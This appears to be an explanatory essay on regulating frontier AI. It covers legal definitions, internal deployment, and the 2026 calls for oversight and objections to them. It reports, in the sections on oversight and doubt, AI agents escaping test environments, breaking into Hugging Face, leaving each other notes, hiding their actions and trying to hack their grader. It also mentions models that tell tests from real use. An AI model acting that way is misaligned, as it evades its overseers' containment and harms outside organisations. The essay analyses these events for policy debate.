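# Calls to regulate and monitor advanced AI, and the problem of defining what is regulated

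## What would it mean to regulate the development of AI, and what must a law define?

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the binding rules that governments place on those who build, sell or use AI. Most of it is recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California enacted SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. Much of this law rests on assumptions that *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces to product regulation. These assumptions are that a company develops a product before selling it, that the danger lies in the customer's use of it, and that the company's duties therefore begin at the point of sale.

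Under monitored development, a public body or an independent evaluator follows the model earlier, while its developer is still training it, testing it and using it inside the company. Either approach needs a clear statement of what it covers. An article in The Conversation argued that laws and policies on AI "simply will not operate" without a usable definition.

### How a model comes about, and what an outsider could see

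Developers build today's advanced AI models by training them on examples, whereas programmers wrote the instructions for older software by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the process into stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. They then feed the data through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units (the weights) when the network makes mistakes. This pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task. In post-training, developers refine the base model with curated examples and rewards for good outputs, testing it as they go. Engineers then combine the model with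 an interface, filters and tools. The company deploys the resulting system to its own staff or to customers, then monitors and updates it. In practice the stages overlap. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

An overseer could learn something different at each stage. Data collection can leave records of where the data came from and what the developer filtered out. Pre-training has a large physical footprint, so someone with access to the data centre's records could tell that a big run was under way and roughly how much arithmetic it used (its training compute). The overseer can't tell from either record what the finished model will be able to do, since new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. That requires test results, but tests could miss a dangerous ability. Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk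 in the real world, and the *Safety Report* adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.

Outsiders know least about the models a company uses only in-house. These models don't get the user complaints, outside research and press coverage that released models do, and Kwon and Casper point out that regulators cannot independently find out that they exist. The internal version of a model may also be riskier than the released one. Companies often run "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and can give them permissions that no customer gets, such as reading the company's code or launching training runs. Companies also use their best models to help build the next ones, so in-house decisions shape what the public eventually receives.

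To address this blind spot, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that developers disclose which tasks their internal models do, whether the models run without human steering for seconds or for days, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make the model fool its monitors. Developers would also report benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The paper concedes that these disclosures could alert competitors to a training run early or push them to speed up their own work. It therefore suggests that developers publish summaries and give the details to regulators or auditors in confidence.

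That does more to reduce secrecy than to ensure honesty. An overseer who receives only answers has to trust them, so access to a company's systems is much more useful. David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the internal monitoring and security systems at the AI company Anthropic and, according to Charnock and colleagues, found several new vulnerabilities.

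Governments already oversee other industries before a product goes on sale. Kwon and Casper mention American nuclear facilities, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies, which must submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing. Reactor inspectors have an advantage, though, because a reactor is much the same machine from one visit to the next. An AI company can retrain an internal model continuously and connect it to other models, until it is hard to say where the system under inspection ends.

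### Names for the things and the parties

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that a present-day AI *model* consists of its trained parameters, which are the numbers set by training, and its architecture, which is the layout of the network that uses them. A *system* is a model plus the components around it, including an interface for inputs and outputs. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts.

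The difference between a model and the system built on it can decide who is held responsible for a harm. In a Chinese case over the application AlienChat, the court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material. It found them at fault, and not the underlying model, because components of their system had led the model to produce the material. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its underlying model, and let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that the data may by then have been embedded in the model itself, where a remedy applied to the service could not remove it.

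The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) uses *developer* for the organisation that creates a model; the corresponding term in the EU AI Act is "provider". A *deployer* puts a system to use, like a bank that runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. A company that uses its own model in-house is both. The primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) concluded that "deploy" could in most cases be read more broadly than release to the public, and that some definitions expressly include internal use. Many readers will still take "deployment" to mean public release.

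A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so a model can leave the class without changing, because better ones arrive. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold for size or training compute. Its boundary moves with the technology and with the tools and permissions a model is given. That definition is sensible for a survey of risks, but a company that must determine whether it owes the government a filing needs a firmer one, so each law sets its own.

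### The parts of a rule

A regulation has four parts. The *scope clause* states which things, persons or activities the law covers. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides scope into what the law regulates, whom, where and from when. The *trigger* is the event or condition that brings a duty into force, such as a sale or a measured capability. The *duty* is what the regulated party must then do, and *enforcement* is how compliance is checked and what happens after a breach.

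SB 53 shows how these elements fit together and where they can fail. According to Kwon and Casper, the law expressly covers companies' internal use of frontier models, but it doesn't define terms on which the trigger depends, such as "extensively". Developers must summarize the risks from internal use every quarter and report any serious incident within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers, but it provides no register of the developers it covers and no independent check on what they report. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would let regulators demand code, data and model weights. However, enforcement would apply only to systems released outside the company, so a developer that kept its model internal would face no sanction, whatever the model could do.

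A law's scope clause is *over-inclusive* if it covers things that do not pose the problem the law is meant to address, and *under-inclusive* if it misses things that do. It can easily be both. Suppose a law defines AI as a machine able to achieve goals in the world. Schuett argues that this would cover game-playing programs, which hardly need regulating, and exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goal. In the EU, over-inclusion is also a legal defect, because the principle of proportionality forbids measures that go further than their purpose requires.

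A single word can change which systems a definition covers. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available *exclusively* within the organisation that developed it. Charnock and colleagues deliberately leave out that condition because it would exclude a model that a company both sells to the public and uses to build its successor, and they are worried about models being used to build their successors.

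### Three ways for a definition to fail

A law might cover "a machine that performs tasks requiring human intelligence". This wording is invented, but similar definitions exist. Schuett's survey of definitions includes one from the British government's Office for AI that refers to "tasks commonly thought to require intelligence". If a legislature had enacted the invented clause in 1975 and required makers to test each such machine at its task before selling it, the law could have applied to pocket calculators, which shops already sold, and to chess programs, which programmers already had running.

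When a dispute arises years later over a clause written in 1975, asking what has changed since then helps identify the problem. The clause was *vague* from the start if competent readers already disagreed in 1975 about whether it covered a given machine. It is *obsolete* if the machines have changed but readers still apply the words as they did then. Its *meaning has drifted* if an identical machine counted in 1975 but no longer does.

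The clause is vague about even a pocket calculator. Long division takes intelligence when a person does it, so on one reading the clause covers the calculator. On another reading, a task "requires" intelligence only if nothing can do it without intelligence, and division does not qualify because a calculator does it by following a fixed procedure. This second reading could leave the clause covering little or nothing, since it would exempt every machine that succeeds by a known procedure. Nothing learned about calculators since 1975 settles which reading is right. AI100's *Defining AI*, part of a 2016 Stanford study, discusses whether a calculator is intelligent and places calculators and brains on one spectrum, differing in scale, speed, autonomy and generality. That view is reasonable for scientists but of little use to a court, which needs a cut-off. The difficulty lies in the word "intelligence".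 In 2007 John McCarthy, a pioneer of the field, considered whether it had a solid definition that did not refer to human beings, and answered "Not yet," as quoted by The Conversation. Vagueness also has legal consequences, since the US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning".

The chess program was an easier case in 1975. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had observed in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, first presented in 1949, that people generally considered skilful chess to require thinking. He wrote that a machine that played skilfully would force people either to admit that thinking can be mechanised or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". The program stays under the clause if they admit this, but drops out if they restrict the concept, even though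 neither its code nor the statute has changed. AI100 describes this drift of meaning as a repeating pattern, the "AI effect", in which people grow used to a technology and stop counting it as AI. The panel asserts this without measuring it.

There are two replies to the chess case. One could say that "intelligence" kept its meaning and people merely learned that brute calculation is enough to play chess. The program's maker still ends up with a machine that the law no longer covers, but the remedy may differ, since a legislature can fix the meaning of a word but cannot stop people from learning things. The other reply, from Schuett, is that the AI effect concerns what people generally *call* AI and need not affect a specific definition in a statute. A law that listed techniques, for example, could ignore changes in how people use the term. This seems right, and it suggests that the example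 clause is weak because it takes its key term from ordinary speech without defining it.

A reader from 1975 who saw a chatbot of 2026 draft contracts and write working software would readily say that the clause covers it. The wording is clear enough here and its meaning has not changed, but the technology has. The clause and its duty are designed for a machine that has a set task and that the maker can test once and then sell. A chatbot has no fixed list of tasks. The World Internet Conference describes AI as moving from generating information to carrying out tasks with tools, so what a system can do depends partly on the permissions someone gives it after the sale. The developer also keeps updating it. The company may have used the underlying model internally for months before any sale triggered a test. The clause is also now far too broad, since it treats a modest program that tidies up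 e-mails the same as a frontier model.

Making a legal definition of AI more precise can also make it go out of date sooner. The most precise definitions name particular techniques, but as Schuett notes, it is highly uncertain whether developers will still use today's techniques in the future. The broad academic definitions of AI have lasted for decades largely because they are so loose.

Several of these failures can occur together, as they did with "model", a word regulators themselves use. In 2022 the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many governments have borrowed, described AI models as "actionable representations" of a system's surroundings. That suited older designs, in which one component predicted how the world would behave and another decided what to do. The description was already out of date, because the networks behind chatbots are not obviously representations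 of anything and do much of the deciding themselves. Engineers kept calling them models anyway, and by 2024 the OECD was describing a model as a core component of a system that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs. Sun and colleagues, who traced these changes, conclude that the meanings shifted because the dominant technology changed, not because anyone set out to refine the definitions.

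## Why do scientists, AI companies and governments call for oversight, and who disagrees?

Whether a legal definition of AI is too broad or too narrow depends on the problem the law is meant to solve. In 2026, scientists, company executives and heads of government described that problem in public letters and essays, and several AI companies asked governments to regulate them. Their opponents include the White House, some smaller AI companies, and campaigners who want strict rules but distrust the companies asking for them.

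### The argument for oversight

Most of the calls rest on some version of this argument:

1. When an AI company makes a mistake during development, the harm can fall on people who have no dealings with it.
2. A company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that don't.
3. Outsiders cannot see what the company's own staff see while a model is in training or in internal use.
4. Nobody could undo some of the possible harms.

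Therefore a body outside the company, with legal powers, should check how companies develop advanced AI before harm occurs.

Each premise rules out a milder remedy. Contracts could deal with harm that fell only on customers, and voluntary restraint might be enough if caution had no downside for a company. Investors and journalists could press a careless company if they could see what it was doing. Courts could award damages afterwards for any harm that money can repair. The argument also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that the overseer would do more good than harm and could reach every developer that matters. Much of the opposition disputes these two assumptions.

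The best evidence that AI can harm outsiders comes from July 2026. Companies test new models in closed environments, often as *agents*, programs that take many steps with software tools without a person directing each one. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of such an environment and broke into Hugging Face, whose site AI developers use to store and share code. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that the agents left notes for each other and tried to hide what they had done. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Anthropic then discovered its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. A configuration error had given those models internet access. Meta disclosed a similar breach, according to The Straits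 Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks every developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he points out that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work. He also grants that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. The incidents show that a mistake in testing can affect outsiders, but not how serious the next one would be.

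An AI company can slow down on its own for weeks, but probably not for years. Two companies slowed down in 2026. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September, and Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Anthropic's delay was only about six weeks, but Amodei called it substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. He thinks safety research could make good use of an extra year or two. Google, meanwhile, released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) noted. In February, Anthropic had also removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate,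 according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*.

Anthropic's delay also shows how little outsiders can check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter TechTrenches, pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the day training began. A filing of 26 October offers some corroboration, because in it Anthropic had told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. METR learned something useful by reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, but it needed Anthropic's invitation to do so. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

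The premise about irreversible harm has the least direct evidence. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the company, put the chance above 10 percent. These are insiders' judgements, and there are no past cases to test them against.

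One argument for oversight, which needs no forecast, is that some harms cannot be undone or fully compensated. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer cannot recall the copies, and Amodei gave better protection of the weights as one reason for delaying the next model. Damages also do little about a harm larger than the company's assets. Amodei wants existing liability law to stay in force but argues that it cannot ensure safety by itself. Liability alone would be enough only if the threat of a lawsuit deterred companies from risks they might not survive to pay for.

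### What the calls asked for

The first well-known call was also one of the most drastic. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares learning from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

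Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, released a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no measures. It was easy to sign partly because it committed signatories to so little. More than 350 people signed, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* (2023).

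In October 2025 another statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. A legislature that adopted this proposal would have to define superintelligence. The 2023 letter had at least named an existing model for comparison, though it gave no way to measure "more powerful".

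In *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of frontier AI. They wanted the ability to slow development down, but did not ask for a slowdown. They feared that AI systems would soon train and develop other AI systems, speeding up progress beyond what people could understand or control. El Patagónico, in *Más de 1.100 expertos en IA reclaman poner límites a su desarrollo*, counted 550 signatories from Anthropic, 369 from OpenAI and 202 from Google. A month later, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter on AI-powered cyberattacks that was mainly about strengthening defences to protect potential victims.

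In an essay of 12 September, Amodei called for an actual slowdown, citing the Hugging Face attack and a rapid acceleration in AI progress since the summer. He attributed the acceleration mainly to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. He proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators immediately, but the other two steps depended on competitors and governments.

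Nine days later, 22 political leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore and the president of the European Commission. They called on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and members of the United Nations to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

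The leaders did not ask for a slowdown. They demanded "mandatory" testing from companies, although only a government can make a test mandatory. If "deployment" means public release, the tests would not cover in-house use. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the statement was not binding and specified no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories, and a rule that left out both the United States and China would not cover most of the companies that prompted it.

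By the end of November Amodei had turned his general plan into an outline for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he set out five principles for companies at or near the frontier, and Mynavi News summarised them in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026):

- Companies would assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would disclose serious incidents.
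- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
- Independent evaluators would have access close to that of employees.
- After training a model with greatly improved capabilities, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
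- The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a given capability level without matching safety and security.

The waiting period is the most unusual of the five. During it, a company can sell the new model and continue research with people and older models, but can't use the new model to speed up work on its successor. This gives human researchers time to study the new model. Anthropic says it is trying a 14-day waiting period itself, with an exemption for safety and security work.

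Each of these powers needs a rule for when it applies, including what counts as greatly improved and when a company is near the frontier. UA.News observed in *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* that Amodei names neither an amount of computing power nor a capability level, and leaves the threshold to a regulator. The exemption is also hard to define, because research that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful. TechTrenches pointed out that, for now, Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety work.

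On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and Hassabis endorsed a call from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

### What had become law by December 2026

The main American response was a voluntary accord, which companies can ignore without breaking the law. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported that month. Amodei welcomed it as advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

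On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen found "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. None of his five principles had become federal law. The existing statutes, such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, all predated the summer's incidents. SB 53 does not give any authority the power to stop a training run.

Amodei had expected legislation to be slow. In September he wrote that companies should set voluntary standards in parallel, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. By November he argued that only a legal mandate could make everyone comply. He also wanted any federal law to be a minimum, leaving the states free to go further in most areas.

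### Would the rules protect the big companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan *regulatory capture*, meaning that an industry's leading firms shape its rules to protect themselves from competitors. He argued that a large laboratory with a single family of models can afford to comply, but that the scheme would not work for the many small custom models businesses now make. An audit with a fixed cost that is minor for Anthropic could cost more than a small model earns.

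Sacks also expects delay. In August he called a proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. He added that the regulators of aircraft and medicines take years to approve new products, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). A company whose product is out of date in months could not survive that wait.

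Amodei replies that the rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, which should spare the small custom models the costs of compliance. That depends on where the law sets the threshold, which he has not specified. Safety advocates also worry about some smaller models, because people can download them and remove the safeguards. If a legislature lowers the threshold to cover those models, it will impose costs on the businesses Sacks has in mind, and if it doesn't, the law will leave out a danger that its supporters take seriously. The capture objection is therefore partly about the law's scope, which nobody has defined yet.

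The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by UA.News, doubts that this is how capture happens. He says that it usually develops over years and mostly in private, whereas politicians are debating AI openly before a wary public. He adds that business loses power as an issue gains political importance. His argument seems right about the passage of a law, but it is less reassuring about the years afterwards, when voters have lost interest and the companies' lawyers still attend the hearings. Some of the drafting has also happened in private. In October a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's main lobbyists publicly promised changes, including to the provisions on whether federal rules would override state ones.

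Some defenders answer that the fear is genuine. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". He may well be right, but a company can sincerely fear its technology and still ask for rules that suit it. A better test is how a particular provision affects new competitors.

Commentators also question whether the regulator would do its job well. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does want those officials to follow a clear procedure, which would help prevent arbitrary decisions but not incompetent ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, has the opposite worry in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He supports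 mandatory risk reports and audits but thinks companies could comply only on paper. He says Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for SB 53 and another that it actually uses. Both men could be right about an agency that had sweeping legal powers but too few experts to use them well.

### Antitrust

Amodei's September plan relied on rival companies agreeing to limit what they produce, and such agreements may break antitrust law. He therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce that law, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He argued that regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let the incumbents cooperate. He was giving his personal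 opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the Trump administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The suspicion is reasonable, because a cartel would also want its members to spend less on competing with each other. Albergotti has argued that a slowdown would help the laboratories financially, because each new model costs more than the last. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

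Whether companies need an antitrust exemption depends on what they want to do. Antitrust experts replied to Amodei that existing doctrines already allow companies to coordinate against catastrophic risks, and several pointed to an earlier statement by the authorities that companies may share information on cybersecurity. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. But *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* (Loupia, 2026) reports that some American specialists fear a collective slowdown would be an illegal agreement between competitors.

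Legislation would avoid much of this difficulty, because if Congress imposed the same waiting period on every frontier company, the companies would not have to agree among themselves. Suspicion of private deals is therefore a reason to prefer a public rule, and Amodei moved toward that position in his November essay. The part of Ferguson's objection about barriers to entry would remain, and its strength again depends on whom the law covers.

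### China and the White House

The White House objects mainly on grounds of competition. President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that he vowed in September to prevent the "destruction" of the AI industry. The argument behind this objection is that American rules bind only companies within American reach, so a slowdown would give the lead to a rival government that may be less careful and has its own military uses for AI.

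Amodei accepts much of this. He rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He proposes slowing China as well, through restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised *distillation*, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one.

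The waiting period could reduce the United States' lead over China. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed a company's progress by that long, each wait would use up between a sixth and a half of the lead. The actual delay should be shorter, because the company's staff and older models would keep working in the meantime. But the wait would recur with each big advance, and it would slow progress more as new models did more of the research. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. That might be true for one wait, but it is harder to judge for a series of them.

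An agreement binding both countries would remove most of the objection, but there is little trust between them. Trump suspected a ploy to help China, while the Chinese newspaper Global Times, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China's AI back. The two governments have nevertheless discussed AI safety and taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline is useful after something has gone wrong, but it does not let either side verify that the other has slowed down. Without that verification, much of the competitive argument still holds.

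### Distrust of the companies

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics of the company published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The signatories, who disagree about almost everything else, include organisers of the campaign to pause AI, the entrepreneur Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster, and the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow.

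The charges have some documentary support beyond the abandoned commitment to pause. Mint reported that Anthropic's share filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, and presented this as a potential competitive advantage. The Center for AI Safety also alleges that the company tried to weaken bills in California and New York while supporting oversight in public. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) that the company's leaders warn of human extinction in public while boasting to investors about the same technology. Anthropic did not immediately comment to The National. A spokesperson had told reporters in September that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

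None of this is an argument against oversight. Several signatories want much stricter rules than Anthropic does, and if the company's promises are unreliable, there is more reason to have someone else check them. Amodei himself wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Those who disagree have interests too. Jensen Huang, who disputes the need for a slowdown, is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers.

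Distrust does weaken the evidence for oversight, because much of what the public knows about the incidents, the pace of progress and the abilities of unreleased models comes from companies that were raising money at the time. VandeHei and Allen mention reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe the companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. Readers have no independent way to tell whether this is an alarming disclosure or advertising, but a regulator with access to the models would.

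### Doubt about the danger

Some critics think the danger is exaggerated. In 2023 Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks and was then at Meta, wrote that AI researchers usually reacted to "prophecies of doom" by "face palming" (quoted in Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat*). In May 2025 Sacks accepted that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries, but said there was no evidence for the level of alarm.

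The incidents of 2026 have made part of that outdated. Agents did leave their test environments and attack real organisations, and they cooperated while doing it. Sacks has since said his biggest worry is a company that trains a superintelligence to consider itself free to reject human instructions, which makes him harder to count among the unworried. But a break-in that did little damage is still very far from human extinction, and the argument from one to the other depends on forecasts about models that do not exist yet. Someone can accept every reported fact about July and still think Hubinger's estimate is far too high.

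Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects that talk of extinction draws attention away from dangers that already exist, such as the military use of AI in systems that kill people. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that governments should confront present and future dangers together. They could do so in principle, but laws cover only some dangers. None of Amodei's five principles deals specifically with military use or mass surveillance, so a government could adopt all of them without addressing Shoker's concern.

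Doubters also blame the incidents on carelessness by the companies. Anthropic's models reached the internet because someone had misconfigured a test. If carelessness is the main problem, security standards for test environments and prompt reporting of breaches would deal with much of it, and a law could leave the pace of research alone. If the agents' own conduct is the problem, better containment only delays it, and the case for controls on training is stronger. The evidence from July fits both explanations. Weak containment let the agents out, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. A law against carelessness could apply to anyone who runs such tests, while a law on the pace of research would have to define which models are dangerous enough to hold back.

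## Can the meaning of "intelligence" and "machine" depend on how people treat machines?

A law that singles out dangerous models has to describe them in words, and those words could come to cover different machines after the legislature has voted. The invented clause of 1975 had this problem with chess programs, which fell outside it if people stopped counting skilful chess as thinking. A more general argument implies that legislators should expect such changes:

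1. Whether the word "intelligent" correctly applies to a machine depends partly on how people respond to the machine.
2. People's responses change as machines become part of social life.
3. Laws on AI borrow words like "intelligent" and "machine" from ordinary speech.
4. So the laws come to cover different things without anyone amending them.

The argument depends on the word "correctly" in step 1. People's opinions about machines depend on the people who hold them, but opinions can be wrong. If most people wrongly believed a certain mushroom was poisonous, a ban on selling poisonous mushrooms still wouldn't cover it. According to step 1, intelligence differs from toxicity because people's responses help determine whether a machine is intelligent.

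Step 1 is a philosophical claim. Evidence about usage bears on step 2, and the later steps depend on how legislators draft laws and how judges read them.

### Turing's two remarks

Much of the debate goes back to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science. In the last section of a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, headed "Intelligence as an emotional concept", he wrote that whether people regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. He added that people who can explain and predict an object's behaviour feel little temptation to call it intelligent, so one man might think it intelligent while another, who had found out its rules, did not (quoted in Proudfoot, 2020, *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*).

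Turing then described an experiment in which a poor chess player plays against an opponent in another room. The opponent is either a second poor player or a "paper machine", a person who works out each move by following written rules with a pencil. Turing had tried something like this and reported that the player might find it quite difficult to tell which kind of opponent he was playing.

Two years later, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing extended the game to conversation. An interrogator questions a hidden man and woman to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A computer then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. This is the *imitation game*, now better known as the Turing test. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words" and educated opinion would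 have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

The prediction covers both a change in the use of words and a change in opinion, which Rapaport (2025) contrasts in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*. If the use of words changed, someone who said in 1950 that no machine could think and someone who says today that one can might both be right, because they mean different things by "think". If only opinion changed, one of them is wrong. Floyd (2022), in *Revisiting the Turing Test*, emphasizes the change in the use of words. She reads the imitation game as a social experiment in how people's ways of speaking to each other evolve when machines are present.

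### Proudfoot's formula

Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, takes "emotional concept" to be Turing's name for what philosophers now call a *response-dependent* concept. Whether such a concept applies to a thing depends partly on how suitable observers respond to that thing. The standard example is colour. According to a response-dependence theory, something is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. A tomato reflects light the same way whether or not anyone is looking, but reflecting light that way counts as being red because of its effect on human viewers.

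Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’*, adapts the formula to computers. In slightly simplified form, a computer is intelligent *if*, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator during an unrestricted imitation game. Each term has a purpose:

- *If* replaces "if and only if". Doing well in the game is enough for intelligence, but Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail.
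- *In the actual world* excludes an imaginary machine that simply looks up a stored reply to every possible conversation. No such machine could exist, because the number of replies is too large.
- *An average interrogator* corresponds to the normal viewer of colours. Turing wanted people who were not experts on machines, and in a 1952 broadcast he suggested a jury of them.
- *Appears intelligent* is the response itself, the counterpart of looking red.
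- *During an unrestricted imitation game* gives the normal conditions, like daylight for colours. The interrogator may raise almost any subject. The machine is out of sight, so its looks cannot count against it, and the human contestant provides a comparison. If an interrogator tends to see minds everywhere, that should help both contestants equally.

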